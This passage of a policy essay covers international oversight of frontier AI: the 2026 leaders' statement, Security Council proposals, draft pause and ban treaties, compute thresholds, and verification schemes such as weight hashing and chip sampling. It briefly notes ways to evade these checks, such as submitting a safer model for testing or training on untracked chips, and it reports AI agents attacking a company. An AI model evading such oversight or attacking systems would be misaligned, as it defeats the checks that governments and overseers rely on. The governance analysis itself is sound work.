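The first request calls for a "mandatory" test but is oddly addressed to companies, which can't impose a test on their competitors. A government would have to pass a law. The third request is cautious, because an institution that convenes states only gives them a meeting, and they might leave it without agreeing on anything. But a model's capability triggers the meeting, not its release, so the states could meet while the developer is still deciding what to do. State B has no forum that works this way.

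The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The signatories therefore govern very few of the companies that could make a dangerous release, although they govern many of the people it could harm.

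The countries that didn't sign had different reasons. The United States opposes global regulation of AI in general. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister preferred to work on safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, and suggests that France may have wanted to lead work on its own text. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that week that countries should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". A framework that requires consensus would give China a veto.

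Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer an IAEA-like agency inside the UN, but he wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it was tied to the UN (enikos.gr's *AI*).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. In Eriksen's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026), the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin says it has no real power. The same is true of almost any first step towards a treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch makes a more troubling objection. He says that a worldwide agreement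 would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law. Governments can do both at once, but ministers who have just signed a statement may feel less pressure to enforce the laws they have.

### Proposals to the Security Council

Two days later France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a meeting on AI and invited several company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems, so that states could see what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their commitments. Finally, he called for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

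The proposed ban would be the easiest to agree on and would probably change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method, and its great weakness is its lack of inspectors. Only the second proposal would give an international body substantial work. Amodei runs a company that such a body would oversee, so he may expect it to comply more easily than smaller rivals, although it would also have to open its models to foreign governments.

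Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also asked for stronger standards for disclosing incidents. But he told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he defended open models as a remedy (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio urged governments to set up binding frameworks and said the race between companies was "not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The meeting produced no agreement (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

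A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change, according to the Irish Times. In a framework convention, states accept general duties first and negotiate detailed protocols later. This worked quickly for the ozone layer. The 1985 convention set no limits, but a protocol added them in 1987. Progress on climate has been slower, and the states that agreed a convention in 1992 are still arguing about what it should require of them.

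France got its own text in November, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a joint pledge by six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the pledge lacks enforcement power.

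### Draft treaties

Researchers have proposed stronger international oversight than governments have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require outside oversight of any training that used more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and a network of AI institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The existing network of institutes tests models but has no authority over anyone, so its members would have to make it a regulator.

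One of the earlier proposals is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work. Other developers are told and pause related work too, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards exist. If all developers take part, a careful company need not fear that its rivals will overtake it while it waits.

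The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. The draft would ban any training that takes more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the ban would cover new models much weaker than today's best. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

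| Proposal | Trigger | Power | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | A model crosses a capability threshold, still to be defined | Set standards, convene states | Still to be negotiated |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training passes a compute threshold and audits find an unacceptable risk | Pause development | Audits overseen by AI institutes |
| Superintelligence agreement | Planned training exceeds 10^24 operations | Forbid the training | Tracking chips and checking their use |

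Two further proposals are less complete. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* proposes combining the flexible national commitments of climate diplomacy with testing, limits and verification borrowed from nuclear control. ControlAI, a campaign group, has designed a set of licences for countries to write into their own law. One would cover any data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. The data centre's owner would have to track the hardware and check who the customers are. Any treaty would need national laws of this kind, because an international body has no police to enforce its rules at data centres.

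Drafters also have to decide how hard it should be to leave a treaty. A notice period helps only if it is longer than the time a developer needs to finish and release a model, so the three months in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be too short. Drafters could instead penalise withdrawal. Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, a country that left would presumably lose its certificate and, as a result, its access to members' markets and specialised hardware. Countries with their own chips and a large home market could bear that loss more easily, and their departure would matter most.

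### Defining a threshold

A compute threshold is useful because officials can apply it before training starts. In practice, an H100 chip performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a developer with 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290. An inspector who knows the size of a data centre can therefore estimate what its owner could train there.

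But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would soon miss models with that ability, while lowering the threshold each year would cover more and more harmless projects.

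Capability thresholds relate more directly to the dangers people fear than computing thresholds do, but testers can apply them only once a model exists, and tests make mistakes. Suppose 50 new models a year are tested and five are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag about nine, half of them harmless, which would make an automatic ban on flagged models hard to defend. It makes more sense to use a computing threshold to decide which models to test, and to respond to a bad result with a second test or a meeting.

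Whatever the threshold, members will need to update it quickly. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to its lists of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. That was quick for a treaty, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

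A developer won't hand its weights to inspectors who might be working for a competitor's government. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the same worry through "managed access". The host may cover equipment, switch off screens and negotiate which rooms inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in some other way. AI testers could similarly work on the developer's premises, use isolated machines and take away only the results.

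For open weights, testers can also easily confirm that the developer releases the model they tested. They compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. After publication, anyone can compute the hash again and compare. This would reveal whether a developer had submitted a safer version for testing and published another, but not how users will modify the model afterwards.

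Checking a limit on training is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer keeps enough records to show which training run produced each snapshot, and inspectors examine a sample of chips. A small sample is enough for a large run. If a forbidden run uses 10,000 chips and inspectors pick each chip with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that they pick none of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. But the scheme depends on knowing where the chips are, and sampling can't detect a run on chips that a government keeps in an untracked warehouse.

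None of this is ready to use on a large scale. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job in some respects, because plutonium is radioactive and can't be copied.

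### Acting before a release that takes days

A writer for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed after an earlier Security Council debate on AI that the UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams". Treaty procedures can be quick, though. In a challenge inspection, inspectors can be inside a site about five days after the host gets notice. Deciding what to do about their findings takes longer, as the Iranian case showed.

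The most important question is whether a developer may release a model while the body is still deciding. If it may, anyone who wants the release can win by dragging out the discussion. Under European merger control, companies must notify the European Commission of a large merger and may not complete it during a first review, which normally lasts 25 working days. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved. An AI treaty could copy both rules, barring release during the review to protect other countries and setting a deadline to protect the developer.

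A standstill works only if developers give notice early, but today they may move from a limited release to a public one within days. They would also have to accept a fixed wait even for models that turn out to be harmless. That wait is easier to justify for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

### The case against such a body

A body that can stop a release has power over who gets the most capable technology, and large companies or governments might gain control of that body. Hugging Face, Delangue's company, used a Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An international body that made such models scarcer might have left Hugging Face worse off.

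Supporters can reply that the US Commerce Department already holds this power, since it cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide without giving detailed reasons. A treaty body could be limited to temporary delays and required to publish its reasons, with no vote for the states directly involved. This is a fair reply about procedure, but a body with narrow powers could still acquire broad ones later.

The second drawback is lost innovation. A two-month delay to a model that speeds up medical research may harm patients whom nobody will ever identify. Everyone would notice an attack on a power grid, so officials will tend to be too cautious. Deadlines help, and so does restricting the treaty to the few models each year that pass a high threshold. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the September statement doesn't explicitly call for a slowdown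 in AI development.

The hardest objection to answer is that states may stay out or cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI treaty without the United States would bind none of the leading American developers. Explaining his reluctance to cooperate with China, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Irish Times reports that he thought the United States was ahead "by a lot".

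A treaty can be written to take effect only when all the important countries have joined. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it still isn't in force. Starting without the leading powers avoids that delay but gives those countries' developers an advantage. For now, a treaty between the United States and China with few other members would probably affect frontier releases more than one with 150 members that included neither country.

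### The test case under a conditional treaty

Suppose A and B have both ratified a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and A's model was above the treaty's compute threshold. Suppose also that the treaty includes a 30-day standstill, a second test and a two-thirds vote, all invented for this example. A would have had to pass a law allowing it to stop a release, a law it lacks in the original example.

B files its finding on 2 May, and the developer cannot publish before 1 June while the review continues. By 5 May the network has chosen two institutes from other countries. They test the model on the developer's premises, using a simulation of B's control systems so that B doesn't have to reveal its real weaknesses, and report on 19 May.

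If the two institutes can't reproduce B's result, the developer publishes on 1 June as planned, having lost only some staff time. If they confirm it, members vote on a pause of, say, 60 days, with A and B abstaining. If the vote passes, A must order the developer to wait, and B's water and electricity companies have that time to repair their software. The retraining problem would remain after the pause, so members would have to decide whether the repairs had made the remaining risk acceptable, including for countries that run the same software and haven't fixed it. The treaty also needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt if the two institutes disagree, and negotiators would probably fight over that clause more than any other.

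A could announce on 20 May that it was leaving, but the three-month notice period would keep it bound until 20 August. It could also ignore the vote. B could then cite a clear breach and lawfully take proportionate countermeasures, though the weights would be public. The developer might also try to publish through a subsidiary in a country that never joined. The treaty could prevent this only if A had agreed to control its companies' conduct abroad.
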